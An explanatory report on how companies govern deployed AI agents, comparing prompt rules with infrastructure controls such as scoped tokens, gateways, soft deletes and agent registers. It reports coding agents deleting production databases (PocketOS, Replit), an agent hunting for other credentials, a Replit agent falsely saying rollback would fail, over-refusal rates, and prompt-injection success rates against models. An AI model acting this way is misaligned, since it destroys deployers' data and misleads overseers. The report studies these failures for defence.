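# Safety as infrastructure or as a product feature: how companies govern the AI agents they deploy

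## What it means to build an agent's safety into infrastructure or into a product

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and acts through software tools without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and give the agents access to databases, cloud accounts, customer records and payment systems for this work. A company that uses an agent in its own operations is the agent's deployer, whether it built or bought the agent.

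A company that deploys an agent can put safeguards in the agent product, such as the instructions the model reads, the product's settings, and the prompts that ask a user to confirm an action. It can also put them in the systems around the agent, such as a database's access rules, the approval step before a software release, or the logs and backups that another team runs. Their placement largely determines what happens when the model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, and who in the company is responsible for the result.

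### From a request to an effect

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent as a system in which a model repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. Ordinary software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Drawing on talks with firms in mid-2026, they describe two common patterns of use. Firms give staff coding and research assistants, whose output a person or a program can check, and give customers much narrower agents, which process submitted forms or resolve queries under strict limits.

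Before a task starts, the model receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing text instructions about its role and its limits. It then works through tool calls. A tool call is a request to other software to read, write, send, buy or delete something, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence:

1. The company's application sends the model a message, together with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one accepts.
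2. The model returns a structured block of text that names a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The application reads that block, runs the operation and sends the result back.
4. The model makes another call or finishes.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same flow. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers, rather than the customer's code, run the operation. In both cases, the model only requests an operation, and other software can run or block it.

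The code that carries out a call has to prove to the target service that it may act, commonly with a token, a string that serves as a credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies the "bearer" token, which works for anyone who holds it. The service checks each token's lifetime (one hour in the paper's example) and its scope, the set of actions, resources and environments that it permits. If a call needs more than the scope allows, the service returns an error and does nothing. It does not examine why the holder made the request, so it responds the same way to an agent that has misread its task as to one that is working well.

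For this reason, much of the practical advice on agents concerns what their tokens can reach. The guiding rule is least privilege, which gives an actor only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, applies the rule to software processes as well as people. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two everyday examples of breaches: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

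The environments a token works in matter as much as the actions it allows. Most companies keep a live system that customers use, called production, and a copy for testing, called staging. An agent working in staging can destroy live data if its token also works in production, as happened at the software company PocketOS. A token that works only in staging gives the agent no access to customers' data. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistaken or hostile action can damage.

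### Two approaches and three tests

Safety as a product feature means safeguards that live inside the agent product and belong to the team that ships or uses it. Safety as infrastructure means safeguards that live in shared systems outside the agent, hold whatever the model decides, and have an owner other than the team shipping the agent. Three questions tell them apart:

1. Does the safeguard hold if the model ignores it?
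2. Can the team shipping the agent switch it off?
3. Does someone outside that team answer for it?

For infrastructure the answers are yes, no and yes.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) makes a clear case for asking about the model. A limit written into a prompt depends on "the same fallible reasoner" that does the task. Millstone instead proposes a checkpoint outside the model, where tool calls leave for other systems. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do there, and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow that grant. Millstone proves, under stated conditions, that no agent-specific policy can allow more than the owner does, which is the second test in mathematical form.

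Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, argues on organisational grounds that companies should build access control, logging and approval once, as a shared layer. If every application is its own "governance island", each team must solve these problems again, and some will do it badly. Sure also holds that trust belongs to the whole system around the model. The paper presents a reference design, with no measurements to support it. It notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell many of the parts, and that all three offer agent identities and ways to enforce policy on what agents do. A deployer can therefore buy infrastructure, but the tests still apply to what it buys, because a purchased control that the agent team can turn off in a settings page is still a product feature.

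Most deployments mix the two approaches, and official advice encourages this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules together with deny lists and constraints that the agent cannot override.

### One refund limit, built twice

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent that may issue refunds of up to $200, and the team that ships the agent writes that limit in the system prompt. A customer reports that a $900 television arrived broken and says a manager has already agreed to a full refund. If the model returns a tool call with the order number and an amount of $900, the retailer's code passes it to the payment service, which confirms that the token is valid and permits refunds, then sends the money. Neither the code nor the payment service can stop the refund for exceeding the limit, because only the model was given it.

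*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a model breaks rules of this sort, including amount limits, in simulated business software with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent. With no policy in its prompt, the agent had no way to know the rules, and it carried out a forbidden call in over 98% of the episodes built to provoke one. With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to between 13% and 15%. The agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Another model wrote the hostile requests to induce violations, so the violation rates suggest what a determined fraudster might achieve and overstate how often ordinary customers would cause violations.

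A wrong refund may also pass unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied airline customer-service agents in a benchmark whose tools execute any well-formed call, including calls that the written policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the failures left the booking record wrong but raised no error, and the transcript looked clean. Adding fixed checks that read the booking before any change went through increased the share of tasks done correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. The newer gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller, unrepeated run. Stronger models released since then may fail less often, but a permissive tool will still execute any forbidden call that reaches it. In a retail benchmark whose tools already refused invalid requests, the same kind of check added little.

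The retailer can get that second sort of tool by putting the cap in the payment service, which the payments team configures to reject any refund above $200 that arrives with the agent's token. The model may still submit a request for a $900 refund, but the service returns an error, and the agent hands the customer to a clerk with a higher refund limit.

An intermediate option is for the agent team to write the check into the agent's own code. The model cannot bypass it, but the team can quickly delete it without anyone else knowing, and an adoption target may give them a reason to.

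| | Sentence in the system prompt | Check in the agent's own code | Cap in the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds if the model ignores it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent team can switch it off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone outside the team answers for it | No | No | Yes, the payments team |

How the checks are built can change these answers. Reddy and colleagues wrote theirs to let a call through whenever the check itself crashed, so that a crash wouldn't block legitimate work. If a retailer did the same, its cap would stop working whenever the software enforcing it crashed. And if the agent's token also lets it edit the payment service's settings, the cap depends on the model not changing them.

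The cap is also cruder than the sentence. It sends a valid $250 claim to a clerk, but allows five $180 refunds for the same television unless the service also adds up refunds by order. Millstone's evaluation excludes aggregate limits of that kind. The payment service also cannot apply a rule such as "refund only goods damaged in transit" until somebody turns the rule into code and supplies the facts it needs. Shang and colleagues make this point about automatic checks in general, which is why they train a separate model to judge the calls that fixed rules do not cover. A sensible retailer would keep the prompt for matters of judgement, perhaps with a lower limit of $100, and rely on the payment service to enforce the ceiling.

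### Older ideas behind the infrastructure approach

This approach predates AI. Accountants have long kept any one person from both starting and approving a payment. Banks call this maker-checker. One employee enters a transaction and another confirms it, which takes time but makes both fraud and honest error harder. Under the US government's rulebook, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), federal managers should give priority to preventive controls, which act before money is paid out, as the refund cap does.

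Information technology added change management. Google's *Introduction* to its handbook on site reliability engineering describes a traditional conflict between developers, who wanted to launch features, and operations staff, who wanted the service to stay up. Because most outages followed a change, operations staff put reviews and gates in front of launches. Gates that only slow a team down give it a reason to avoid them, and developers escaped review by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates".

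Google's answer, which grew out of a seven-engineer team formed in 2003, was to agree in advance on how much of the time a service must be available. The business sets this target, and the remainder is the error budget. A target of 99.99% leaves 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year. While some budget remains, developers can take risks with releases; once they have used it up, releases can stop for the rest of the quarter. Google concedes that product teams may not accept the stop unless management imposes it. From experience, its engineers also attribute roughly 70% of outages to changes in live systems, so they release changes to a few users at a time and keep a quick way to reverse them. This limits the damage from a bad change even when every reviewer has missed the fault.

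### Agents compared with employees and with ordinary software

Companies can also govern agents with many of the practices they have long used to manage people who make mistakes. Reid and colleagues list giving each role only the permissions it needs, having different people initiate and approve an action, keeping audit trails, and checking suppliers. They add that an identifiable party should be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out, and the guardrails around it, as a manager is for a team. Their framework draws on published research and consultations with industry, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

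The comparison fails in several ways. The prospect of dismissal restrains a clerk but not an agent. An agent can also do a great deal of damage before anyone notices, and an escalation procedure designed for the pace of human work soon receives more cases than its reviewers can read. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy makes only one clerk's worth of errors, and a colleague may notice them. When a company runs many copies of one agent, every copy has the same flaw in its specification. Having a different model do the checking helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

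Ordinary software is also fast and runs in identical copies, but its programmers fix the sequence of actions in advance, so testers can run that sequence before release and expect much the same behaviour afterwards. An agent chooses its sequence as it goes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions and that agents may chain tools together in unanticipated ways. In the airline tests, the small model succeeded in 29.6% of its attempts but completed only 8% of the tasks correctly in all five trials, so one successful test run is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

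The agencies' guide also describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. A user asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A conventional patching tool would have had no function for deleting them, but with an agent, the access rights have to prevent such actions.

A cap on each refund also protects the retailer less when its agent works quickly and runs as many copies. Suppose the retailer runs sixty copies and each handles ten refund requests an hour. If customers discover a phrase that makes every copy pay the maximum, a cap of $200 per refund still permits losses of $120,000 an hour. The payments team would also need to limit the total that the agent's tokens can pay out in an hour, with the limit low enough for a person to step in before the loss becomes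 serious.

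## Where a safeguard is enforced: instructions, product settings and access controls

A refund limit in the payment service applies just before the money leaves. A company can also intervene earlier, while the model is choosing what to do, or afterwards, by reversing the effect. An action can pass seven points, from the model's choice to a lasting result, where something may stop or undo it.

| Point | Who controls it | How it commonly fails |
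|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model's developer | The model still makes some harmful requests, at a rate the deployer cannot set |
| System prompt | The maker of the agent product and the team using it | The model ignores or misreads the text, or meets a case that the text does not cover |
| The product's own guardrails | The product's maker, through settings that users or administrators choose | Somebody turns them off, or they misjudge an action |
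| Gateway that checks tool calls | Usually a platform or security team | The action takes a route that avoids the gateway |
| Token's scope | Whoever creates the token, within the options the service offers | The token permits more than the task needs |
| Target service | The service's operator | The service carries out any request with a valid token, however destructive |
| Recovery path | The service's operator, and the deployer for its own copies | The backups disappear along with the data |

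The guardrails in an agent product include confirmation prompts, sandboxes and classifiers. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network addresses. A classifier here is a second model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. The gateway is the kind of checkpoint that Millstone proposes.

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. PocketOS's founder and the company that hosted the database have both published accounts, so readers can trace the deletion request through most of these points, although nearly all the detail comes from those two parties.

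### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider, and used the coding agent Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to send Railway commands. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume, which held the production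 database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's backups of that volume were lost too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

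Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it took two days. Crane's long post predates the recovery, so retellings based only on it overstate the permanent loss.

The post also reproduces the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is not evidence of why the agent acted, although Crane calls it a confession and treats it as testimony. A model asked to explain a disaster generates a plausible explanation, and it can recite the rules because they are in the text it was given to read, as the programming site The Daily WTF points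 out. The request that Railway received does show what the agent did. Apart from the agent's reply, neither company's account explains how a task in staging led to the identifier of a production volume.

### How the request got through

Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for a flagship model and had written explicit safety rules into its project configuration. One of the rules the agent quoted in its reply forbade destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume through a web request is not a git command, but a careful engineer would see that the reason for the rule still applied. A rule in a prompt works only if the model makes the same connection.

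The next safeguard was in Cursor itself. In spring 2026 Cursor told users that terminal commands needed approval by default, and that its list of pre-approved commands was "not a security guarantee". Crane does not state which approval setting PocketOS used. A confirmation prompt may have failed to appear, somebody may have approved the command without reading it, or the team may have turned prompts off, as The Daily WTF assumes. Product guardrails can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that failure to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent.

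Cursor has since changed its guardrails, introducing Auto-review as the recommended default mode in May 2026. As Cursor's *Run Modes* describes it, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, other terminal commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier decides whether to allow the rest. By default, the sandbox can reach only a list of common developer sites. Railway's API is not on that list, so under today's default settings the command that deleted the PocketOS volume would have to pass the classifier. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent can still ask the user to approve it.

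Since October, users can also require the agent to ask before it reads files outside the project, though the default still permits such reads. The setting does not protect a token stored inside the project. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say that agents on developers' own machines are risky partly because they are so close to credentials and production systems. Company administrators can decide which modes are permitted for all staff, rather than leaving that decision to individual developers. But Cursor describes its modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary" (Cursor).

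Crane mentions no gateway at PocketOS. A gateway that checked only the agent's registered tools would have missed the request anyway, because the agent wrote it as a terminal command and sent it straight to Railway. PocketOS would have needed a checkpoint on the network route to catch it.

Railway offers agents a safer route through a server that uses MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools). The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab claims in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent cannot go rogue this way. That is true at most for agents with no other means of access, because anyone or anything that finds an ordinary token on disk can still use the API directly.

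### What each side meant by a scoped token

Crane and Railway disagree most directly about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it gave full control. Crane also says that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years, and that nothing in the creation process warned PocketOS that a token made for domain changes could delete a production database.

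Abdelwahab replies that narrower scopes existed. A Railway token could cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and outside applications could ask a user for specific permissions. PocketOS's token had account scope, the widest available. But Abdelwahab concedes that the interface "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway promised to review the design.

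The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a token and found that its scope depended on where in the interface the user created it. Railway never asked the user to choose permissions, and even the narrowest token could do anything within its one environment. Railway's *Public API* documentation still lists the same token types. So Crane was wrong that Railway did not scope tokens by environment, but right that a customer could not create a token for domain changes alone.

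Limiting PocketOS's token to one environment might not have saved the database. The token managed domains for the company's services, presumably including those in production. If so, a token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the production volume. Allowing the token only to change domains would have stopped the deletion, whether or not the agent recognised its mistake.

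A customer later asked on Railway's forum how to give an agent read-only access (dimau, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer was that no read-only token existed. It suggested using the MCP server and written instructions for the agent to ask before changing production. When a service offers no suitable access scope, its customers end up relying on the prompt again.

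PocketOS left a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent backup outside Railway. The Daily WTF lists both as failures of the company as well as of its suppliers. A deployer cannot add a missing scope to somebody else's API, but it can keep tokens out of files the agent reads, review and revoke old tokens, or choose a provider with finer controls.

### Making a deletion reversible

Railway already had a safeguard against mistaken deletions, but only in its dashboard. When a person deleted a volume there, Railway held the data for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. The same deletion through the API was immediate.

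Another customer had run into this difference on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes finding two volumes attached to one database, deleting one through the API to resolve the conflict, and then discovering that it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The post does not mention an agent, and people could make the same mistake. Railway staff knew that the API lacked the protection.

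After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour window. In this process, called a soft delete, the service marks the data as deleted immediately but destroys it only when the window ends.

Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because cloud providers rarely build such steps into their APIs and normally treat a valid credential as proof that the caller intends the request. Many callers are also automated scripts, with nobody present to confirm anything. A delay lets those scripts work as before, and it protects the data whether an agent or engineer made the request by mistake or a thief made it with a stolen token.

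The 48-hour window for restoring a deleted volume has limits. The database stays offline until somebody restores it, and somebody has to notice the deletion in time, though the whole window can pass over a weekend. The window also covers only the deletion of a volume. An agent with access to the database can empty its tables without deleting the volume, and the company then needs backups to recover the data.

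Crane and Railway also describe the backups differently. Crane concluded from Railway's documentation that they were stored in the same volume as the data, and so were not really backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. On the day, the backups appeared to PocketOS to be gone, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell it otherwise. Railway now delays deleting backups too.

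Other customers cannot count on a similar recovery. Railway still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so it recommends logical dumps, which export a database's contents to a file. In a later forum thread, *Database Recovery*, the user persone950 asked for help after deleting a production database by mistake, and Railway's support bot answered that the company does not recover data lost through users' own actions. A deployer that wants to be able to recover its data itself needs a copy with a different provider, protected by a credential that the agent cannot access.

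### The Replit freeze

An instruction had failed in much the same way nine months earlier. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system was to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies from the live database.

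In traditional software teams, the release system often enforces a freeze by refusing new changes. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent kept its access to the live database throughout. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Like an agent's account of its own motives, its statement about whether data is recoverable needs checking, in this case against the backup system.

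Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Over the following weekend, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, in Masad's words "to prevent this categorically" (The Stack, 2025). It also announced a mode for planning changes with the agent without risk to users' code.

Replit says the agent now cannot modify the production database and reads it only through a read-only copy. If a user removes a production database, Replit can restore it for up to seven days. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because its changes to the structure of the development database carry over when the user publishes the application. At that stage, Replit flags changes that might destroy data and waits for the user's approval. The separation applies to the database that Replit manages, but some applications connect to an outside one instead.

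### Violations that take more than one step

A token with narrower permissions would have been enough for PocketOS, because deleting the production volume was wrong whatever the agent had done before. Whether other actions are harmful depends on what preceded them. An agent's job may include both reading confidential files and emailing customers, but an email sent after reading a confidential file may leak its contents.

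Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, build a formal argument on this point. They call the sequence of steps that an agent takes its execution path, and define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, and s* is the action the agent proposes next. Σ is a company-wide record of relevant facts about all agents, such as which kinds of data each has read. The function returns the probability that s* would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor who later enters the same inputs gets the same answer.

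Ordinary access control is a simple case of this function. It ignores P and uses only the agent's identity and the type of action proposed, returning 0 if the action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if not. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it makes some paths less likely but does not evaluate the action the model eventually proposes.

An agent might send the same email in two runs but break the rules in only one of them, because of what it read earlier in that run. A check that ignores the agent's earlier steps has to allow both emails or block both, so it will either let the violation through or block legitimate work.

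Suppose a company labels its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most secret), and an agent is allowed to read the sales files and write to customers. The company adopts one of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues propose. If an action sends data outside the company, the policy returns the highest label the agent has read so far, divided by 4, the highest possible label. Otherwise it returns 0. If the agent reads a public price list and a confidential file about a pending merger, labeled 3, and then emails a customer, the policy returns 0.75 for the email.

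| Step | Highest label read so far | Access control | Path policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the merger file | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Email the customer | 3 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

If the agent had skipped the merger file, the same email would have scored 0. The company might allow actions that score below 0.5 and hold anything higher for a person to review. The software that applies the policy only has to store the highest label, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path at every step.

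The policy is also crude. It does not check what the email contains, so a message containing only public prices still scores 0.75 once the agent has opened the merger file. It depends, too, on someone having labelled the file correctly. The score is a rough indicator of severity rather than a true probability. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current systems use such scores this way, and that calibrating them would take many recorded runs in which people have marked the real violations.

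Combining scores can also push an action over the limit when no single policy would have stopped it. The framework calculates the chance that an action violates at least one policy as 1 minus the product of (1 − π) across all the policies. If ten policies each return 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

Some violations involve more than one agent, so the framework includes a shared record. For example, a bank may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about pending deals. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent, each can stay within its own permissions while the bank breaks the rule.

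All of this requires a gateway that checks every action before it happens. If the gateway stops working, the company must either halt its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues hold that halting is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantee. An agent that can write and run code may bypass the gateway, as the PocketOS agent's direct request would have bypassed a gateway for registered tools. It may also pack many operations into one script, which the gateway treats as a single step. The remedy for both is to limit where the agent can run code and which network addresses it can reach.

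The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product of this kind. The argument about paths holds without data, but measurements are still needed to show how many real violations such a gateway would catch and how much legitimate work it would delay.

### What access rules cannot judge

Even a path policy can enforce only the rules somebody has written, and often whether an action is acceptable depends on whether the user wanted it. An Anthropic employee asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. An engineer who manages cloud accounts may legitimately need to grant either role, so an access token for that job may well allow both. Catching the error therefore requires comparing the action with the request.

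Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier inside the product. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic based the classifier partly on a log of its own incidents. In one, an agent encountered a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. The classifier's default rules block such a search, even if the agent is allowed to read every file involved.

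In Anthropic's tests in March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

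Later figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), look better. The classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, far more than human testers did when they saw the same commands in confirmation prompts. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of those run with the classifier and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

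The choice of model also matters. Anthropic paid the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks, ten times each, that used hostile text in a web page or file to try to turn the agent against its user. With the products' approval checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI's Codex has a safeguard comparable to Anthropic's classifier, in which a separate agent grades requests to act outside the sandbox (OpenAI). With that safeguard on, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 5.83%. With the classifier on, none of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models. In this test, the difference between the models was larger than the reduction from adding the safeguard to GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out the protections in each company's own browser tools.

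A deployer that relies only on access rules gives up a good deal of protection, including the drop in violations that Shang and colleagues got by putting a policy in the prompt. When a model makes fewer bad requests, every later check also has fewer to catch, and there are fewer interruptions.

However, the rates vendors publish depend heavily on the cases they test. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, it got 12% of them through at first and 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test built around ambiguous requests in operations work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An 11% miss rate on dangerous commands may be tolerable if the agent's token only gives access to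 staging, but with a token like the one at PocketOS, a company can lose its database through a single miss.

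## Who owns an agent's permissions

A token as broad as the one at PocketOS results when somebody requests access, a person or a default setting determines how much to grant, and nobody revokes it. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe that companies have managed such decisions about their staff for three decades. They argue that most organisations still cannot say what their AI systems can access, or who is responsible when those systems cause harm. The routine for staff starts with a hiring date and ends with a leaving date, but an agent has no such dates unless somebody records them.

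### From request to revocation

Suppose the retailer from the refund example is setting up its support agent, which has to look up orders and issue refunds. Each permission should pass through six steps.

| Step | Who decides | Record | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The head of support, who wants the agent | Purpose, actions, systems, end date | The request names a goal but no actions |
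| Grant | The teams that run the order and payment systems | Scope and approver | The agent gets everything, because that is quicker |
| Use | The payment service, on every call | The agent, the person it acted for, the action | Several agents share one token |
| Review | The head of support (is it needed?) and the payments team (is it too wide?) | Date, reviewer, permissions removed | Nobody looks again after launch |
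| Transfer | The departing owner's manager | The new owner's name and acceptance | The owner leaves and the agent keeps its access |
| Revocation | Either owner, or the security team in an emergency | Time, reason, credentials cancelled | Copies of the token, or agents further down a chain, keep working |

Requests go wrong because people describe what they want done and leave the model to choose the actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to triage some tickets. The instruction doesn't specify which tickets the agent may close or whom it may email. Standard token scopes help little, because a scope such as `files.read` cannot specify the purpose of the task, the documents concerned or when the work is finished. Someone has to turn the instruction into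 what Surapani and colleagues call an authorisation envelope, which lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, sets a time window, and defines how far the agent may delegate.

The team that runs a system knows what each permission can destroy, so it should decide which ones an agent gets. It should also decide how long the access lasts. Kurtz and Krawiecka favour "zero standing privilege", under which an agent receives each right when a task needs it and loses it when the task ends. But the agent must prove who it is before it can ask for anything, and that proof is itself a credential. Surapani and colleagues would use one credential that identifies the running software and permits nothing else. The authority to issue a refund, for example, would come separately, after a check on the user, the policy and the particular call.

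The payment service should check authorisation again on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support system that relies on stored authorisation decisions. An attacker who takes over one component, a third-party scheduling tool, can invoke account functions that should have needed a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

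Shared tokens make agents harder to audit as well as harder to control. If the refund agent and a marketing agent use the same token, the log identifies only the token, so nobody can tell which agent issued a refund. The retailer also cannot cancel one agent's access without cancelling the other's.

Permissions need regular review because an agent can gain access to more systems without any new grant. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments through an added tool. Because the company has deployed no new code, no ordinary code review takes place. They want each new tool to require a new approval. A reviewer can also compare an agent's permissions with the log of its actions. If an agent used only three of its twelve permissions last quarter, its owner should justify the other nine or give them up. A program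 cannot safely remove unused permissions on its own, because an agent may use a permission it needs, such as restoring a backup, only once in two years.

An agent is orphaned when the person responsible for it leaves and nobody takes over. It may keep working, so nobody notices. Microsoft tries to prevent this in Entra, its directory service for company accounts, by requiring a sponsor for every agent identity. The sponsor is a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose. A group can be the sponsor, so that the duty survives one person's departure, but its members can easily leave the duty to each other. A sponsor can name a successor before leaving. Once the last sponsor has gone, an administrator or one of the agent's technical owners has to name a new one, under the procedure in Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*.

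The reasons to revoke an agent's access are more varied than the reasons to close an employee's account. Surapani and colleagues list the end of the task, the removal of a tool, a change to the prompt or model, a leaked credential and abnormal call patterns. They distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it, but keep the record in both cases because investigators may need it after the agent has stopped.

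If the support agent hands part of its authority to a second agent, cancelling the support agent's token may leave the second agent's token working. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers a system called VERA that keeps a graph of who passed authority to whom. Removing one link cuts off a shared agent only if no other valid path leads to it. This is convenient for routine changes, because the marketing team keeps its access to a translation agent when the support team stops using it. In an emergency, though, a responder who removes only the link that caused the trouble leaves the agent able to act through the other team's link.

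### The agent register

The records from all six steps are most useful when they are kept in one place. Microsoft advises companies to keep a single inventory of their agents, with the owner, purpose, platform and access scope of each, and says a small company can start with a manual list. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on smaller firms, proposes a one-page charter for each agent that also lists its forbidden actions and how to shut it down.

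A register of agents and keys soon stops matching what is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that companies periodically compare the two and deny access to any agent or key missing from the register. Denying access makes the register a control as well as a record, because an unregistered agent then cannot reach the payment service.

It also makes slow registration more harmful. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures drive staff to build shadow agents, which are unregistered, have no assigned owner, and work through an employee's own access or a key on a laptop. The service an agent connects to may receive only a generic key. They propose making it easier to register an agent than to bypass registration, by quickly issuing narrow credentials to anyone who signs up.

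### Borrowed rights, own accounts and delegation

A company can look up who is responsible for an agent in its register, but a service that the agent calls has only the identity presented with the call. Let U be the set of actions the user may take, and A the set the company has approved for the agent.

- **Borrowed rights.** The agent works through the user's login or token and may do everything in U.
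- **Its own account.** The agent may do everything in A, whoever is asking.
- **Explicit delegation.** The agent presents its own identity together with proof that the user has authorised it, and may do only what is in both sets, U ∩ A.

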